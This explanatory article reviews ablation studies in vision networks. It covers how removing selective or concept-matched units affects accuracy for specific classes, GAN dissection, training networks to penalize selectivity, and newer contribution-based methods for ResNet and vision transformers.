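The unselective unit is six times as important as the selective one when measured by overall accuracy, but the selective unit is 60 times as important when measured by the worst-affected class. Someone who measured only overall accuracy would conclude that selective units matter less, even though one class depends heavily on the selective unit.

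Zhou and colleagues found real cases of this kind in an AlexNet trained on scenes. Removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for "youth hostel" and by 15 points for "bedroom". Removing a unit sensitive to waterfalls lowered accuracy for the class "waterfall" by 50 points. For more than half the units in the fifth convolutional layer, removing just that unit lowered accuracy by over 10 points for at least one class, while overall accuracy fell by less than 1 point whichever unit was removed.

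Picking the worst of 365 classes exaggerates the damage somewhat, because some class will do badly by chance. Suppose an ablation randomly turns 2% of the answers from right to wrong and another 2% from wrong to right. With 200 test photographs per class, as Zhou and colleagues had, a typical class's accuracy would change by about 1.4 points, and the worst class would lose about 4. Chance could therefore explain some of the smaller losses, but hardly a loss of 23 or 50 points.

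Zhou and colleagues also compared units with random directions. They rotated the layer's values, set one rotated coordinate to zero and rotated the values back. In both AlexNet and ResNet-18, this generally did less damage to the worst-affected class than removing a real unit. The worst-class losses therefore depend partly on which direction is removed.

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether network dissection's scores predict how much the network uses a unit. Removing units with a higher best IoU tended to cause a larger loss in the worst-affected class, but class selectivity predicted this loss better. They suggest that units matched to concepts spread their contribution over many classes, as a unit matched to trees presumably would.

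In a second test, they trained a simple classifier to predict which class would be hurt most by removing a unit, using the unit's IoU with each of about 1,200 concepts. They trained it on units from three AlexNets and tested it on 512 units from two others. It was right for 38.7% of the units, compared with 38.1% when it used the unit's selectivity for each class. The difference is about three units, so neither measure was clearly better. Both did far better than a uniform guess among 365 classes, which would be right 0.3% of the time. So IoU scores do contain information about what a unit is used for, although this test used the full set of scores instead of only the best-matching label.

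*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019), by other researchers, similarly reports that some units mattered for most classes, some only for specific classes, and some for none.

### Removing 20 units out of 512

Bau and colleagues extended the test to groups of units in their 2020 study of a VGG-16 trained on scenes. For each kind of scene, they removed the 512 units of the last convolutional layer one at a time and ranked them by how much each removal lowered accuracy for that scene on training images. They then removed whole groups of units and tested the network on other images, so that units ranked highly by luck would not inflate the result.

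For "ski resort", they measured balanced accuracy, as they had for the airplane unit.

| Units removed | Accuracy for "ski resort" (guessing gives 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 scenes (guessing gives 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | Not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

If the network rarely mistakes other scenes for ski resorts, an accuracy of 81.4% means that it recognizes about 63% of ski resorts, and 53.5% means about 7%. Removing 4% of the layer's units therefore left the network nearly unable to recognize ski resorts, although those units alone were almost enough to recognize them. Across the 365 scenes, removing the 20 most important units for a scene reduced accuracy for that scene to an average of 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

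The network also used the 20 units for scenes other than ski resorts. An overall fall of 0.7 points across 365 classes adds up to about 255 points, and ski resorts account for only about 56 of them. The other scenes must have lost around 200 points between them, which could be a small loss in each or a large loss in a few similar scenes.

The four most important units matched snow, mountains, houses and trees, which are plausible labels for a ski resort. But Bau and colleagues chose the units by their effect and looked up the labels afterwards. The experiment shows that the network relies on a few units, some of which match sensible concepts. It doesn't show that a unit matched to snow is more important than an unmatched one. In their comparison across the whole layer, which is more informative on that point, units that ranked among the four most important for many scenes had higher IoU scores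 than units that were important for one scene or none.

They also found supporting evidence without setting any units to zero. They altered photographs imperceptibly to make the network misclassify them. The units whose activity changed most were those that ablation had identified as important for the original class and the false one. When they made the network classify a ski resort as a bedroom, the snow and tree units became less active and a bed unit became more active, though the photograph showed no bed.

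### Removing trees from a picture

An experimenter can see directly what a unit in an image generator does. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator, which turns a list of random numbers into a picture, against a second network that tries to distinguish the generator's pictures from real photographs. Units in the generator act before the picture exists, so a unit whose activity overlaps with trees may help to produce them.

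Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, defined the effect of a group of units U on an object c as

effect(U, c) = (area of c with U forced on) − (area of c with U forced off)

averaged over many pictures and positions. An automatic labelling network measured the area. Since a unit can overlap with an object without causing it, they searched for the groups with the largest effect.

Bau and colleagues switched off 20 of the 512 units in one layer of a generator that produces images of conference rooms. Depending on which 20 they chose, this removed most of the people, curtains or windows. Tables and chairs became smaller or sparser but rarely disappeared. Bau and colleagues suspect that the generator has learned that a conference room must have chairs. Windows were similarly hard to remove from bedrooms.

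The 2020 study tests dissection's scores more directly, because Bau and colleagues chose the units by their IoU with trees before measuring any effect. They switched off the 20 units that best matched trees in a generator of church scenes, which reduced the area of trees by 53.3% over 10,000 pictures. The buildings remained, and the generator filled in walls and windows that trees had hidden. Units with a high IoU for trees therefore helped to produce trees, but nearly half of the tree area remained and must have depended on other units.

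They also switched on the 20 units that best matched doors. Doors appeared on buildings, in a size and style that suited each one, but almost never in the sky or on a tree. The effect of a group of units therefore depends on what the rest of the network is doing, and a label doesn't include that information.

Ablation can also confirm a judgement made by eye. In the 2018 study, Bau and colleagues looked at the ten pictures that most activated each unit and picked out 20 units associated with visible flaws, which took about ten minutes. Switching these units off reduced a standard measure of the difference between generated and real images from 43.16 to 27.14. Switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17. Human raters preferred the repaired pictures to the originals 72.4% of the time, compared with 49.9% for the random ablation.

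Results from generators may not apply to classifiers, because a classifier can compute something in one layer and discard it in the next, whereas everything visible in a generated picture has to come from information in the generator's layers.

### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation shows what happens when a trained network loses a unit, but not whether the network needed to develop such units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, studied this by adding a term to the quantity that training minimizes:

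loss = classification error − α × average selectivity

A negative α penalizes selective units, and a positive α rewards them. Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 networks for each setting. These results are from a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet.

| α | Average selectivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 0.35 | 51.6% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.6% |
| −3 | 0.12 | No clear difference from ordinary training |
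| +5 | Higher than in ordinary training | About 25% |

A moderate reduction in selectivity improved accuracy, and even a threefold reduction did not clearly reduce it. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy at every setting tested. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only about 2 points.

The penalty might have moved selectivity from single units into mixtures of units instead of reducing it. Leavitt and Morcos checked this by searching for the most selective mixtures, and found that the selectivity of these mixtures fell too.

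This is strong evidence that networks can classify images well without very selective units. It doesn't show that an ordinary network makes no use of the selective units it has, because the penalty produces a different network, much as remove-and-retrain does. An ordinary network may still depend on a selective unit for particular classes and classify them worse when that unit is removed. Zhou and colleagues' results are about ordinary networks, so the two studies are compatible.

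The penalty also applied to class selectivity, not to matches with concepts. The perfect tree unit described earlier has a selectivity of 0.33, slightly below the average in ResNet-18 after ordinary training. A network could therefore reduce its average selectivity considerably and still keep many units like it.

### Does a matched unit count for the class or against it?

More recent work suggests that a unit's activity can be a poor guide to whether the network uses it. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, estimated how much each channel of a ResNet-50 raised or lowered the network's top score on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They then found groups of channels that tended to contribute together, and removed the main channels from the group most closely associated with a class. For "black widow",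 removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy for that class and left other classes largely unaffected. Eliminating a class took more channels when the groups were chosen by activity.

The difference was greater in ViT-B, a vision transformer. In the deeper half of the network, removing the features that were most active for a class hurt recognition of other classes more than recognition of the class itself. Melander and colleagues suggest that these features carry information about the class but are evidence against it. A network dissection label can't show this, since a unit could match snow and still lower the score for "ski resort". In the VGG-16, Bau and colleagues found that the important units mostly became more active as their classes became more likely, so the problem may be less common there.

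In a transformer, a small effect from ablation is also weaker evidence that the network doesn't use a unit. Because of skip connections, removing an entire attention layer from one block of ViT-B lowered performance by only about 10%. Changes in class scores can also be misleading because transformers rescale their values. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) therefore uses the loss of accuracy to test groups of connected units in vision transformers, though it uses changes in class scores for convolutional networks.

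Melander and colleagues chose their channels by class, so their results don't directly test labels for concepts such as snow or lamps. In a direct test on a newer classifier, researchers would choose units by their labels and predict which classes would suffer if those units were removed, before measuring any effect. They would then remove the units and compare the damage with that caused by removing equally active units that match other concepts. If removing the "bed" units hurt "bedroom" and "youth hostel" much more than removing the comparison units did, that would be good evidence that the network uses the "bed" units to recognize rooms with beds.
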